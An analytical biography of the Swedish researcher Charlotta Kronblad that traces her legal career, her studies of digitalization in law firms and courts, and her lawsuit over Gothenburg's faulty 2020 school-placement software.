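# Charlotta Kronblad: from legal practice to research on law and digitalization

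## Legal practice, 2005 to 2016

Charlotta Kronblad is a former lawyer and now a researcher in the Department of Applied IT at the University of Gothenburg. She studies how software changes legal work and how public bodies use it to make decisions about people. She is known for her work on the system that the city of Gothenburg used for school placements in 2020, and for taking the matter to court. The system was used for some 12,000 placements and put more than 1,000 children in the wrong schools, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' page on a 2022 *Tech seminar* she gave.

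Four terms recur in her work. Digitalization is the introduction of digital tools and technologies into work and services to create value. Digital transformation is the wider change in work, organizations and business models that follows. For example, a court digitalizes when it buys video cameras, and transformation begins when higher courts stop calling witnesses back because they can watch the recordings. An algorithmic decision-making system is software that applies coded rules to data to produce decisions, or proposed decisions, about people. An administrative court is a Swedish court that hears disputes between individuals and public authorities, such as those over a tax bill, a driving licence or a municipality's decision to take a child into care.

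Almost everything on record about Kronblad's years in practice comes from her. The fullest account is in her doctoral thesis, *Digital Transformation of the Legal Field* (2021), where she describes her jobs in order, so that readers can judge how her past as an insider may have influenced her findings. She also writes that she opens her talks with her professional background, partly to get a laugh and partly because lawyers in the audience then trust her more. The episodes are therefore practised stories, which she chose because they pointed towards the subject she later studied. The thesis names none of her employers, and her account of these years does not say where she took her law degree.

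Other biographies support this outline but don't add much detail. Her biography at the Stockholm School of Economics, where she later held a research post, lists ten years in "law firms, courts, and legal departments", and the one at the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a think tank, also gives ten years. In *The Last Hour* (2019), her thesis for the licentiate, a Swedish degree on the way to a doctorate, she wrote "almost a decade". Such biographies usually rely on information from their subject, so they are weak confirmation.

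The English word "lawyer" can refer to either an *advokat* or a *jurist* in Swedish. Only members of the Swedish bar association may sell their services under the title *advokat*, and membership requires a law degree, three years of qualified work at a law firm, a recommendation and an exam. Other law graduates may also sell legal advice, usually as a *jurist*. The author's note to her article *Digitaliseringen av juristbranschen* (2018), in the magazine of the Swedish research institute IMIT, describes her as a jurist, which leaves open whether she ever held the title *advokat*.

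### The first law firm

Kronblad's first job after law school, in 2005, was as an associate at a business law firm in a city centre. Associates are salaried junior lawyers who work for the firm's owners, the partners. She bought dark suits and white blouses for the job. The pay was fairly low for the hours. Colleagues noticed who was at their desk, and anyone who went home before six could expect to be asked, "Do you only work part-time?"

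The new technology was the BlackBerry, a mobile phone on which lawyers could read e-mail away from the office. Kronblad recalls that five years earlier lawyers had hardly used e-mail and had sent letters or faxes instead. In 2005 the firm still sent a "real" letter along with any important e-mail. The phone seems to have met no opposition. Its drawback, as she noted in *The Last Hour*, was that clients came to expect lawyers to be reachable.

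Kronblad once used a search engine to find the tax authority's official site, which listed the latest court cases. A partner shouted at her for using "a suspicious legal method" and told her to use the firm's fine library instead. Some caution was reasonable, because lawyers have to know how authoritative a source is, and a search engine will return a stranger's opinion as readily as a judgment. But this page was the tax authority's own, and it was more up to date than a printed commentary could be. By her account, the partner was objecting to how she had found the page. By 2021 she could describe the same search as the preferred way to work.

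### Junior judge in a district court

Early in her career, Kronblad also spent a few years at the district court of a small coastal town. Swedish law graduates commonly do a period of court service, called *tingstjänstgöring*, as one of their first jobs. One lawyer's profile at the law firm Bird & Bird, for example, lists a year and a half as a junior judge. According to Kronblad, only about 30 percent of graduates get a place.

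A district court tries civil and criminal cases, unlike the administrative courts she later studied. In civil cases over small sums, she worked independently as a junior judge, and much of her work was persuading the parties to settle before a formal hearing and judgment. She met people who were crying or furious, and people who needed help or a telling-off. She later drew on these cases when she taught law. In larger civil and criminal cases, she was the clerk. She took notes and made sure the court had a recording of what the witnesses, the defendant or the victim said.

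When she arrived, she recorded testimony by pressing the record button on a sound recorder. Around 2008, courts throughout Sweden began to record testimony on digital video. Her job barely changed. To capture faces and gestures as well as voices, she only had to adjust the camera before pressing the button.

The appeal courts benefited far more. They could now play the recording in the courtroom instead of calling witnesses back to testify again. Appeals went faster, and hearings depended less on whether witnesses turned up. Kronblad mentions no resistance from judges or clerks. The change required very little of the people who carried it out, and it reached all the courts at about the same time, so no single court had to be persuaded to adopt it.

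### Due diligence and the billable hour

Her next job was in the large mergers and acquisitions department of a business law firm. She worked on due diligence, in which a buyer's lawyers read all of a company's written material before the purchase and write a report on the legal risks they find.

In practice, a group of lawyers moved into a small room at the company, often a windowless basement, filled from floor to ceiling with files and binders of contracts. They could work there for weeks, from early morning until late at night, on coffee and Coke. Kronblad calls the work repetitive and often very boring, but it was also good business. In *The Last Hour* she reports that the Swedish legal industry's turnover doubled between 2000 and 2010, and that large firms with departments like this one led the growth.

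A few years later, virtual data rooms had replaced the binders, and lawyers could search companies' documents from their own desks. By 2021, software could pick out unusual clauses, so lawyers could spend their time on the risks it had flagged. Kronblad thought this was a good division of labour, except that the firm lost the hours it had been billing for.

Law firms have traditionally charged clients by the billable hour. If a firm charges 2,000 kronor an hour and a review takes 100 hours, the bill is 200,000 kronor. If software cuts the work to 40 hours, the bill falls to 80,000 kronor, and the firm also has to pay for the software. It can make up the difference by selling the other 60 hours to another client, raising its rate, or charging a fixed price for the review. Otherwise, it has paid for software that reduces its income. Kronblad calls this a "logic trap" and names it as one of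 the starting points of her research.

Hourly billing was easy for both lawyer and client to track, and bar association rules allowed success fees only under specific conditions. Most clients, she writes in *The Last Hour*, cared more about speed and quality than about price. Firms could therefore put many associates on a case, deliver quickly and bill for everybody's time. This suited the partners, because profits generally rose with the number of associates per partner.

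Kronblad's speed had counted against her before any software was involved. At an annual review in her first years of practice (the thesis does not name the firm), her manager told her that her biggest problem was "working too fast". She asked whether anyone had complained about the quality of her work. Nobody had, but the firm made less money from her than from her colleagues. She replied that there was plenty of work waiting and that she could take on more projects in the time she saved.

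Her answer holds if the firm did have more work than it could handle, because a fast associate could then bill as many hours as a slow one and serve more clients. The manager's complaint makes more sense if associates had to wait for a partner to give them the next case, because then nobody paid for the time she saved. In her account, Kronblad does not say how the firm assigned work, and there is no version from the manager. The manager was not persuaded, and Kronblad began to work more slowly. It bothered her that clients were paying for this, so she started looking for a job on the client side.

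### The legal department of a multinational

She moved to the legal department of a large multinational company, which had 135 lawyers in 30 countries. She gives no year for the move. According to *The Last Hour*, Swedish companies were enlarging their legal departments around 2010 and taking over work they had previously bought from law firms. Clients were also starting to question what hourly billing cost them.

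The department's job was to assess legal risks, solve legal problems and support the business. It had good technology and used it. The lawyers worked in different time zones, so they could keep a project moving around the clock by passing it to colleagues who were in office hours. They often worked with people from other professions, yet they dressed in suits and well-ironed shirts and talked in legal jargon, and colleagues elsewhere in the company could recognise "the lawyers" on sight.

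The financial incentive was reversed for in-house lawyers, whose time is a cost to the company, so the company gains when they work faster. Kronblad expected them to welcome digital tools. She was responsible for creating and introducing a digital contract management system and a large platform for sharing the department's knowledge. The lawyers resisted. She thought the systems had obvious benefits and that her colleagues "just did not want to do it".

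The in-house lawyers' resistance to technology puzzled her. She had thought lawyers turned technology down because it cut the hours they could sell, but these lawyers sold no hours. She attributed their resistance to their background. Every lawyer on the in-house team, she writes, had come from a major law firm. They had learned the trade there and kept its habits even though they no longer sold their time.

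The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Kronblad does not report how many lawyers used the systems or what reasons they gave. She also has no comparison group, since by her own account nobody on the team had trained elsewhere. More ordinary explanations would also fit. With a contract system, each lawyer usually has to enter and label documents now so that someone else can find them later, and people in many lines of work put off that sort of task. Kronblad was also in charge of the systems, so she was not well placed to judge how good they were.

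In the preface to *The Last Hour*, written in 2019, Kronblad mentions that she had seen the industry from both the selling and the buying side, but she attributes her colleagues' reluctance mainly to the billable hour and doesn't mention the contract system. The story about in-house culture comes later, in her 2021 thesis. By then a doctoral course had introduced her to institutional theory, which explains behaviour by the shared habits and norms of a field, and she had taken to it enthusiastically. The resistance may well have happened just as she describes it, but her explanation could owe something to what she read later.

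Kronblad kept returning to the question of why lawyers were so hard to win over. In *Smart Contracts – Not so Smart Legal Professionals?* (2018), a paper on contracts that software can carry out, she and Helena Haapio asked this about companies' chief lawyers as well as law firms.

### Out of practice

Kronblad gives several reasons for leaving. She had seen large opportunities in digital technology in each of her jobs, and in most of those jobs she had also seen people turn it down. In *The Last Hour* she writes that her colleagues' lack of excitement intrigued her as much as the technology did. According to the note in IMIT's magazine, she went back to university after ten years in the industry to study a process that she felt was reshaping it. She had also always been interested in an academic career.

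Kronblad found the opening through a LinkedIn advertisement for research on "business model development in a digital context". The advertisement did not mention law, but she saw that she could use the position to study the legal field, which was about to change considerably and which few researchers had examined closely. She applied against what she describes as fierce competition and started as a doctoral student at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg in the autumn of 2016. Chalmers' research record is consistent with that date. It lists her on a project about intellectual property in digitalizing businesses that ran from 2016 to 2018 and was funded by Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency.

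## Doctoral research at Chalmers, 2016 to 2021

Kronblad joined the entrepreneurship and strategy group at Chalmers and began interviewing lawyers that same autumn. She wanted to know how digital technology had affected law firms and courts, and why some lawyers and judges adopted it while others hesitated. Richard Susskind, a British writer on the future of law, and others had already predicted large changes in legal work.

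Each of her two theses is a collection of papers with a long essay that connects them. The licentiate thesis, *The Last Hour* (April 2019), contains two papers on law firms. The doctoral thesis (June 2021) contains later versions of those two papers, plus one on a court and one on the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Its subtitle, *A Bubble in Trouble*, comes from several lawyers and judges who in 2016 described their own protected position as a bubble. One of them told Kronblad that they were "not really interested in leaving it".

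### Interviews in 22 law firms

Kronblad chose two groups of firms that she expected to differ as much as possible. One group was all eight Swedish firms with more than 100 legal staff, and each of these firms was over 30 years old. The other was 14 firms that the legal press had described as digital, or that had a partner who spoke publicly about digitalization. Eight of these had fewer than ten legal staff. She interviewed 15 people in the large firms and 20 in the others, and asked how their firms were owned, managed and paid.

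These are the 35 interviews that Kronblad reports in the licentiate thesis. In the doctoral thesis, she says she interviewed 50 lawyers, other legal professionals and experts in the field, but she does not explain the difference. Most likely, the 35 worked at the 22 firms and the wider study included people outside them. The comparison between firms is based on the 35 interviews. Only 20 of these were spread over the 14 newer firms, so she can have interviewed only one person at more than half of them.

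### Three marks of a professional service firm

A professional service firm, such as a law or accounting firm, sells the expert knowledge of its staff. In 2010 the management scholar Andrew von Nordenflycht proposed three features of such firms. High knowledge intensity means that most of what the firm sells comes from what its employees know. Low capital intensity means that it needs little money for equipment, stock or patents. A professionalized workforce shares a body of knowledge and controls who may practise. Law firms had all three, and researchers treated them as the typical case.

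These characteristics help explain how law firms are run. A firm's main asset is its lawyers' knowledge, and lawyers can leave to start a competing firm, so firms offer them the prospect of a partnership and a share of the profits. Clients can't easily judge the quality of legal advice, so they go by a firm's reputation, address and even price.

Kronblad's *How Digitalization Changes our Understanding of Professional Service Firms* (2020) examines the defining characteristics of these firms one at a time. Knowledge intensity now varies more between firms. Self-driving cars and large data sets raise legal questions that demand more expertise, but digitalization mainly reduces the human knowledge that goes into each service. A firm can turn its advice into a contract template and sell it online many times. One service used a robot to write appeals against parking tickets.

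Capital intensity rose for most firms because they had to buy software, but fell for some that found outside lawyers through online platforms and needed little office space. Professionalization declined as established firms hired people from other professions, such as technology chiefs, and many start-ups stayed outside the bar association, which left them free to take outside investors.

In the licentiate thesis, Kronblad matched new kinds of law firm to von Nordenflycht's four types and added two types of her own:

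| Type of firm | Knowledge intensity | Capital intensity | Professionalized workforce | Kind of law firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology developer, such as a biotech firm | High | High | No | "Legal tech driver" that invests heavily in IT |
| "Neo" professional service firm, such as a consultancy | High | Low | No | "Legal network" whose lawyers work from home or at the client's |
| Professional campus, such as a hospital | High | High | Yes | "Professional mix" of lawyers and, for example, accountants |
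| Classic professional service firm | High | Low | Yes | Traditional partnership |
| Added by Kronblad | Lower | High | No | "Digi-legal firm" with outside capital for IT |
| Added by Kronblad | Lower | Low | No | "Virtual legal firm" that works through online platforms |

This is good evidence that a law firm can now take many forms, but weaker evidence that the industry has changed, because Kronblad picked the 14 newer firms for being unusual. All eight large firms still fitted von Nordenflycht's classic type, and Kronblad acknowledges that most law firms still worked in the old way. A large company hiring a law firm in 2019 would probably have chosen one of the classic type.

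### Why the large firms held back

Kronblad used institutional theory from her doctoral course to explain why firms in one small market reacted so differently. She drew in particular on the concept of institutional logic, meaning the shared assumptions, values and habits that define normal conduct in a field. People mostly follow this logic without weighing the alternatives, and each repetition makes it seem more natural. New technology can introduce rival ideas of what is normal, and until one idea prevails, people have more room to act differently.

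Kronblad (2020), in *Digital innovation in law firms*, identified five practices that expressed the established logic: belonging to the bar association, trading under a family name, billing mainly by the hour, promoting people "up or out", and letting only lawyers manage the firm. Six or seven of the eight large firms used a family name (her text and table give different numbers), and all eight followed the other four practices. Of the 14 newer firms, five belonged to the bar association, three used a family name, six billed mainly by the hour and two practised up or out. Five had brought in a manager who was not a lawyer.

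Under the up-or-out system, a firm reviews its associates every year, promotes some and encourages the rest to leave. Only about 12 percent of associates became partners, according to the licentiate thesis. Kronblad argues that the system filtered out people who disliked how the firm worked. Several people at the newer firms told her that they had left large firms for that reason. If she is right, the large firms trained and then drove away people who became their competitors.

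Hourly billing gave the large firms a more direct reason to hold back, since faster work left them fewer hours to bill. Selling the spare hours to other clients does not fully solve the problem. In an example with invented figures, a department sells 10,000 hours a year at 2,000 kronor an hour, earning 20 million kronor, and 4,000 of those hours go to contract reviews. It then pays 1 million kronor a year for software that halves the time a review takes.

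- If no new work comes in, the department sells 8,000 hours and earns 16 million kronor, or 15 million after paying for the software.
- If clients fill all the spare hours, it earns 20 million again, but only 19 million after paying for the software. It cannot earn more, because it has no more hours to sell.
- If it instead charges a fixed 6 million for the reviews, which used to cost clients 8 million, and fills the spare hours with other work, it earns 22 million, or 21 million after the software. The clients also pay less.

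So at an unchanged hourly rate, the firm loses money on the software even when there is plenty of work. It could also raise its rate, and Kronblad writes that lawyers have largely been able to set their own, so the problem is less serious than it looks. But partnerships had a further difficulty because they usually paid out their profits every year. One partner at a large firm told her how hard it was to persuade the current partners to give up income for a "technology leap". Some partnerships also needed every partner to agree.

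Money alone could therefore explain much of the caution. The large firms were very profitable, and demand for complicated advice was growing. In the licentiate thesis, Kronblad asks why they should change and answers that perhaps they do not need to. Yet in its title she predicted that hourly billing was nearing its end, when all the large firms still depended on it. She expected three "hybrid" firms to lead the way by mixing old practices with new ones. They had grown quickly and were similar enough to the large firms to worry them, but three firms are weak evidence for a forecast. In *Difficulties to digitalize*, she and her co-authors later returned to why law firms adapt less readily than comparable firms.

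In a business that sells hours, it is hard to separate the effects of habit from those of financial incentives. The in-house legal department where Kronblad had worked did not sell hours, but she had only her own memories of it. A court, which does not sell hours either, offered a better test.

### The administrative court in Gothenburg

From 2018, Kronblad and her supervisor, Joakim Björkdahl, followed the administrative court in Gothenburg as it tried to stop using paper. The published article, *Getting on track for digital work* (Björkdahl and Kronblad, 2021), does not name the court, but Kronblad's doctoral thesis does. The court had 500 employees in six departments. The researchers recorded 32 interviews with judges, clerks and administrators, 24 of them in 2019 and eight in 2020 and 2021. They also attended a workshop and meetings of the court's digitalization board.

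The court's management wanted all documents on a digital platform that would notify the next person when a case needed attention. One department already worked this way. On their first day, however, the researchers saw an experienced judge moving paper files between bookshelves to sort migration cases by urgency. The Migration Agency had held most of these files digitally, but when someone appealed, they were printed and trucked to the court.

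Björkdahl and Kronblad sorted the barriers to change into three groups:

- **External barriers** were outside the court's control. The national court administration decided which software to buy, and one interviewee called the system 30 years old. The tax authority sent digital files, while some small municipalities still wanted to use a fax. The court also handled more than 700 types of case, which made a single routine difficult.
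- **Internal barriers** came from the way the court was organized. Departments ran their own pilot projects, and staff said that management had not made clear what it wanted. Clerks who moved between departments met a different way of working in each. Some people feared that one wrong click would lose their work.
- **Professional barriers** came from the judges. Judges decide cases independently, and at this court they also expected to decide how to handle their paperwork. Management felt that it could persuade them but not order them. "We love paper documents," one said.

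The researchers concluded that the judges were the largest obstacle, but their count of how often each barrier came up doesn't clearly support this. Poor software came up 37 times and the judges' independence 30 times, and the professional barriers together made up only 48 of 280 mentions. These counts are a rough guide, since people may find it easier to complain about a computer system than about their own habits or their boss's. Events in 2020 give the researchers' conclusion more support.

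When Covid-19 arrived, judges in every department began to work digitally, even though they still had the old software. Working with paper files required staff to be in the building, so a judge who insisted on paper now put colleagues at risk of catching the virus. One judge said that people had become eager to change "out of loyalty to our colleagues". Management's earlier argument that digital work was more efficient had not had this effect.

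After trying the new routines, judges found other advantages. They could see a list of waiting tasks and no longer had to decipher handwriting. None of those interviewed wanted to go back. Björkdahl and Kronblad also credit the court's management, which had put the platform in place and tested the routines before anyone needed them.

Loyalty is a plausible motive, but people working from home during the pandemic could not hand each other paper files, whatever the judges thought of digital work. More documents were also reaching the court in digital form, which lowered one of the external barriers. Eight interviews cannot show how much of the change came from loyalty and how much from necessity. The researchers caution that they studied only one court and could not tell whether the new habits would last.

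The court study shows that hourly billing cannot be the whole reason why legal workplaces resist technology, because judges, who do not bill by the hour, also resisted it. Kronblad argues that law firms were protecting a profitable way of charging while judges were protecting their independence, and that researchers should stop treating them as one group of "legal professionals".

### Professional advisers in April 2020

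Kronblad wrote the paper on the pandemic with Johanna Pregmark, a colleague who shared her office. In April 2020 they interviewed 24 professional advisers. Twelve were from the legal field, and most of the others were management consultants. The interviews usually took 20 to 30 minutes by phone or Skype, though one took place during an hour-long walk in a park. The two went from idea to written chapter in less than two months, an approach Kronblad calls "quick and dirty".

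They found that advisers had quickly overcome three obstacles to digital work: poor technical skills, a traditional professional culture and a lack of urgency. They predicted that organizations would keep many of the new practices after the restrictions ended and would continue to change faster than before. The interviews are a useful record of that spring, but they could not show what people would do once they could return to their offices.

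### Studying her own field

Kronblad relied mainly on interviews, which are better for learning how people explain their work than for measuring how much it has changed. Her material also comes only from Sweden, whose liberal rules she saw as an advantage. New kinds of law firm were already legal there, so she could more safely attribute their appearance to technology than to a change in the law. But nine of her 14 newer firms operated outside the bar association, which would be illegal in a country where only bar members may sell legal advice. Other researchers have since applied the same three marks abroad. *Flourishing digital technology in professional services firms* (2023) draws on interviews with 49 entrepreneurs and professionals in India.

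She was also a former lawyer interviewing lawyers, and she brought expectations to the research. Kronblad writes that von Nordenflycht's description seemed out of date to her when she first read it, and that her data then supported this "initial suspicion". She had already assumed from her years in practice that the focus on hours was holding law firms back.

Kronblad answers the charge of insider bias by citing the organizational scholar Michel Anteby, who argues that researchers can be personally involved in a field and still keep a professional distance if they are open about their involvement. She therefore describes her career in the thesis. She adds that her background got her into firms that might have turned away an outsider, and helped her challenge stock answers. She also had an assistant, Patrik Sällström, help transcribe and analyse the law-firm interviews, and she tried out her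 findings on audiences of lawyers.

These precautions were sensible but limited. Sällström had recently graduated in law himself, and an explanation can sound familiar to an audience of lawyers without being right. Kronblad's account of her background covers her jobs but doesn't mention that, during the study, she brought a lawsuit in the court she was studying.

### Appeals against automated decisions

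Judges at the court also talked about the cases they expected to receive. Tax authorities, social services and health care providers were automating more of their decisions. In her doctoral thesis, Kronblad points out that if people appeal against such decisions, courts will have to assess whether the algorithms behind them are lawful. A judge would then need to know which rules the software had applied and what the law required. Several judges told her they would need more digital skills to assess new kinds of evidence.

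She had not studied any such appeal or tested what judges could do with one. In her suggestions for future research, she asks whether judges could detect bias in an algorithm, and what it would mean for the rule of law if they could not.

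## The school-placement case, 2020 to 2021

Before Kronblad put those questions in her thesis, she had asked a court to examine an algorithm and lost the case. It began with the school that the city of Gothenburg assigned to one of her sons. Her fullest account is a chapter in Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), an edited book on automated decisions by public authorities. She also wrote a shorter essay for FEPS (2025). The city's notices from the period confirm parts of her account but complicate others.

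### The placements of 30 April 2020

When Gothenburg's districts ran the schools, many of them moved pupils automatically from one school unit to the next. The city later introduced a single school choice, in which parents list the schools they want for a child who is starting school or changing unit. The choice for autumn 2020 was the second. Göteborgs Stad's *Nu öppnar skolvalet inför hösten 2020* (2019), the city's announcement that applications were about to open, promised "better tools" for handling them, more staff and updated rules. It did not mention that software would work out the placements, which, according to Kronblad, staff had previously done by hand with spreadsheets.

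The city posted the results on its website at four in the afternoon on 30 April 2020, a month later than planned. Kronblad had expected her son to go to the large lower secondary school that had taken all the children from his primary school for more than a decade, but he got a place at a different one. Other parents started calling that evening. The children in his class were assigned to eight different schools, and four who lived in the same block were each assigned to a different one. About a hundred children from Majorna, in the city centre, got places at Lindholmen on the other side of the river, which they could reach only by combining tram, bus and boat.

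Some of the surprise may have come from a rule change rather than the software. The city had announced in November that automatic transfers were over and that parents had to apply even if they wanted their child to stay at the same school in a new unit. Kronblad writes that the family had selected a school, but also that they assumed their son would get the usual one unless they chose another, so it is unclear whether they had applied. This change could have split up some classes even if the software had worked perfectly, but it does not explain why children got schools more than ten kilometres away.

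The city's preliminary figures also show that something had gone wrong. The share of children who got their first choice fell from 88 to 78 percent in a year, and the share who got none of their choices rose from 4 to 13 percent. The city warned that the years were hard to compare because parents could now list five schools instead of three. But a longer list should make it easier to get at least one listed school, so the true decline was probably larger.

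### How one wrong placement displaces other children

Swedish municipalities have to give children the school their parents want unless this would deprive another child of a place near home. The City of Stockholm's *Rules for decision on school placement* also presents the parents' wish as the main rule. Kronblad writes that if a school has too few places and the municipality ranks applicants by distance, case law requires it to use the walking or cycling distance. Gothenburg's own rules also used this distance, but the software used straight-line distance and gave too little weight to parents' choices.

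An invented example shows the effect this can have in a city with a river through it. Anna and Erik are both about to start year 7, and each wants the school nearest on foot. Each school has one free place.

- Anna lives on the south bank, 1.5 kilometres from South School. North School is 1 kilometre away across the water but 9 kilometres away on foot.
- Erik lives on the north bank, 1.2 kilometres from North School and 4 kilometres from Hill School.

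If places were assigned by walking distance, Anna would go to South School and Erik to North School. But the software measures in a straight line, which makes North School the nearest for both, and Anna gets the place because she seems to live closer. Erik has to go to Hill School, where he may take a place from a third child. If his parents ask why, they are told that another child lived nearer, which sounds like a proper reason. They could see the mistake only if they knew about Anna and how the software had measured her distance.

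Kronblad adds that the system had the wrong address for some schools. Her two accounts differ on how much weight it gave parents' preferences. In the FEPS essay she writes that it optimised only for distance, while in the chapter she writes that it took too little account of preferences. The chapter's version is safer, since it matches how she reports the city auditors' finding. She does not consider the technology advanced, since it involved no machine learning and anyone could understand the main error once they knew about it.

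### What the city corrected

On 20 May the city apologised. In *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020), it offered new places to children whose assigned school was too far away and not one they had asked for. Too far meant more than about two kilometres for the youngest pupils, four for years 4 to 6 and eight for years 7 to 9. Staff looked for affected children whether or not their parents had appealed.

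But the city did not recalculate the other placements, and it promised that no child would lose a place the family wanted to keep. In the example, Anna would get an offer because her walk is longer than eight kilometres, but Erik would not because Hill School is within the limit.

About 875 families had appealed by then, and about 2,500 had applied to change schools. According to Göteborgs Stad's *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten*, published in July 2020, the city had issued about 500 new decisions for children who had been placed too far from home or had another right to a new place. It had also decided about 2,100 applications to change schools, including some made for other reasons. It made offers on about 500 of these and refused about 1,600, many of them for schools that were already full.

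The figures in circulation count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 12,000 | All pupils in the school choice for autumn 2020 | Göteborgs Stad, May 2020 |
| Over 1,000 | Children in schools where lawful code would not have put them | Stockholm School of Economics |
| 450 | Children placed more than eight kilometres away, whom the city offered a remedy | Kronblad in Vinge and Fjaestad |
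| About 500 | New decisions for children placed too far away or otherwise entitled to another school | Göteborgs Stad, July 2020 |
| About 700 | Children who spent all of lower secondary school in the wrong school | Kronblad for FEPS |

The 450 and the 700 add up to 1,150, which fits "over 1,000", although Kronblad does not say she calculated the total this way. In one passage of her chapter she writes of "thousands" of children in the wrong schools, which no other figure supports. The city's statistics allow a rough check. If the share of children who got none of their choices had stayed at 4 percent, about 1,000 fewer would have missed out.

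The number of wrong placements can only be an estimate because, as Kronblad herself points out, the same children and schools can produce a vast number of different lawful allocations. Whether a particular child was in the "wrong" school can depend on which allocation is used for comparison. The clearest cases are the children placed beyond the distance limits, and those are the ones the city set out to correct.

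### Suing over the whole system

Kronblad sued the city in the administrative court in Gothenburg in May 2020. She requested a legality review of the whole placement process, including the code, rather than appealing her son's placement. In a legality review, a court examines whether a municipal decision was lawful. She reasoned that if the court found the code unlawful, every placement would be invalid and the city would have to start again. An appeal could have changed only her son's placement. She also thought it unfair that a child's chances of a correction should depend on whether the parents had the knowledge and the will to appeal.

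Most children had got their first choice. If she had won, a new allocation shortly before the school year could have taken that place away from some of them, which she does not discuss in her chapter. But a new allocation was the only way to help children like Erik, whose own placements looked correct.

Kronblad argued that the city had fully automated the decisions, which municipalities were not yet allowed to do. She also argued that the software had ignored parents' choices and used straight-line distances, causing errors that spread across the city. In about 20 e-mails, she asked the city for the code, which would have settled much of this. The city neither sent it nor issued a formal refusal, which she could have challenged separately.

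So she gave the court a list of actual placements, with statistics, and argued from them what the rules must have been. For example, if children near the river often get schools on the opposite bank, while children who can walk to those schools do not, the software is probably measuring straight-line distance. The auditors later reached the same conclusions about distance and parents' choices, so her inferences were sound. But this method gave little support to her claim about automation, because a list of placements looks the same whether the software issued them directly or an official approved each one first.

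### The burden of proof

The city denied that the decisions were automated. It called the system a decision support tool, meaning software that proposes decisions for an official to make, and said it had done its best to follow parents' wishes. According to Kronblad, it submitted no evidence for either claim.

In case 6541-20, the court placed the burden of proof on Kronblad. Since the two sides disagreed about the facts, she had to disprove the city's claims and show that the placements were "made by computer software and not by municipal delegates", the officials authorised to decide. The court never looked at the code, and it ruled against her because her analysis of the results was not enough.

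Courts normally expect the person who alleges something to prove it, but Kronblad objects that only the city had the evidence. She argues that the court could have used its duty to investigate and asked for the code, or shifted the burden of proof to the city, as Swedish courts sometimes do when one side controls the evidence. Her argument is strong, particularly on automation. If officials had made the decisions, the city should have been able to name them and show what they had reviewed. She also cites a case in which a municipality had to account for the information behind its decision, but the Supreme Administrative Court decided that case in 2024, too late to guide the judges in her case.

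Kronblad appealed on these grounds, but the administrative court of appeal refused her leave to appeal. Around December 2020 she turned to the Supreme Administrative Court. She argued that people cannot defend their rights against an automated decision if they can't see the algorithm or the data. She added that lawmakers were preparing to allow municipalities to automate decisions and that the courts needed to give guidance.

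### The auditors' report

The city's auditors published their findings on 17 March 2021, while the case was still pending. Göteborgs Stad's notice, *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021), reports that they found serious failings in the school choice. They gave the committee of politicians responsible for compulsory schools two recommendations and an *anmärkning*, the more severe of the city's two grades of audit criticism. They still supported discharging the committee from liability.

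This account comes from Kronblad's summary of the report *Grundskolenämnden – granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020*. Headteachers and the software's developers had warned the school authority about the straight-line distances, but it ignored the warnings. Staff made only a few spot checks before publishing the placements, partly because the authority worried that administrators might be tempted to change individual results. Under the authority's own rules, a supervisor should have received every decision that went against a family's wishes. This did not happen, so the person who formally made those decisions never saw them.

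That last finding weakens the city's defence most. On paper an official had decided, but software can hardly support an official who doesn't see its proposals. Kronblad sent the report to the Supreme Administrative Court as new evidence. The court refused leave to appeal in a standard response without reasons, as it is entitled to do. She later wrote that the courts' blindness "extends all the way to the top". Because the court gave no reasons, its refusal doesn't show that the judges misunderstood the case. It also didn't clear the system, since no court ever ruled on whether the code was lawful.

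The software was only part of the problem. After an internal audit in August 2020, the director of the school authority apologised again. Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020* (2020) lists the changes the director had decided on, including a reorganisation and new placement rules that would follow school law more clearly. Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) summarises an outside review from December, which found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on individual case officers, although a sample of cases showed no wrong placements as a result. The review also found that instructions had changed during the work, and that the lack of a case-handling system created a risk that staff had altered decisions without good reason.

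People therefore took part in some of the placement decisions. But this does little to support the city's defence, because the review also covered school changes and the later corrections, and the city did not specify in its summary which decisions the case officers had influenced.

### The law on automated municipal decisions

In 2020, Swedish government agencies could let software make decisions, but municipalities could use it only as support, which is why the city's description of its system mattered so much. An amendment that took effect in July 2022 let municipalities automate decisions too, and school authorities may now use software to propose placements or to decide them.

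If Kronblad sued over the same system today, her argument about automation would fail. Her arguments about distance and parents' choices would not depend on who or what had made the decision, but without the code she would have the same difficulty proving them as before.

### Plaintiff and researcher

In the FEPS essay, Kronblad writes that she was moved to sue by the injustice of the situation and by the fact that the algorithm had placed one of her sons. In the chapter, she writes that the case had "nothing to do with me trying to correct my own child's placement". The two accounts are compatible, since she discovered the problem through her son's placement and in both accounts wanted the court to deal with all the children. But a new allocation would have reopened her son's placement, so she had a personal interest in winning even if changing his placement was not her aim.

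Her third reason was research. She wondered whether judges would understand algorithms as evidence, and decided to turn the lawsuit into a research project. In the essay she mentions her PhD as part of the background to this, but in May 2020 she was still a doctoral student. Both accounts date from 2025, after she had studied the case for years, so it is hard to know how much of the research plan existed when she sued. She acknowledges that losing may have been the best result for her research.

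She was also suing in the court she was studying for her doctorate. She and Björkdahl interviewed people there between 2019 and 2021, so the lawsuit took place during their study. According to Kronblad's thesis, the two also had meetings, lunches and calls with the chief judge and the head of digitalization. Björkdahl and Kronblad submitted their article on the court in January 2021, while her appeal was pending, and the journal accepted the final version that September.

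The study was about how the court moved from paper to digital work, and did not assess its rulings. Kronblad does not name the judges who decided her case or say whether she had met them through her research. The overlap alone is not evidence that she or the court acted improperly, but it was relevant to readers of a thesis in which she argued that researchers should be open about their ties to the field. She does not mention the lawsuit in the thesis, even at the end, where she asks whether judges can assess algorithms.

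## Research posts and work on algorithmic accountability since 2021

After her thesis, Kronblad made the lawsuit she had left out of it her main research subject. She first took a postdoc, a temporary research post for recent doctoral graduates, at the Stockholm School of Economics. Her profile there lists her as a former Wallenberg Postdoctoral Fellow. She held the post by October 2022, when she gave her seminar on the Gothenburg case. She later moved to the Department of Applied IT at the University of Gothenburg but remains an Affiliated Research Fellow at the Stockholm school.

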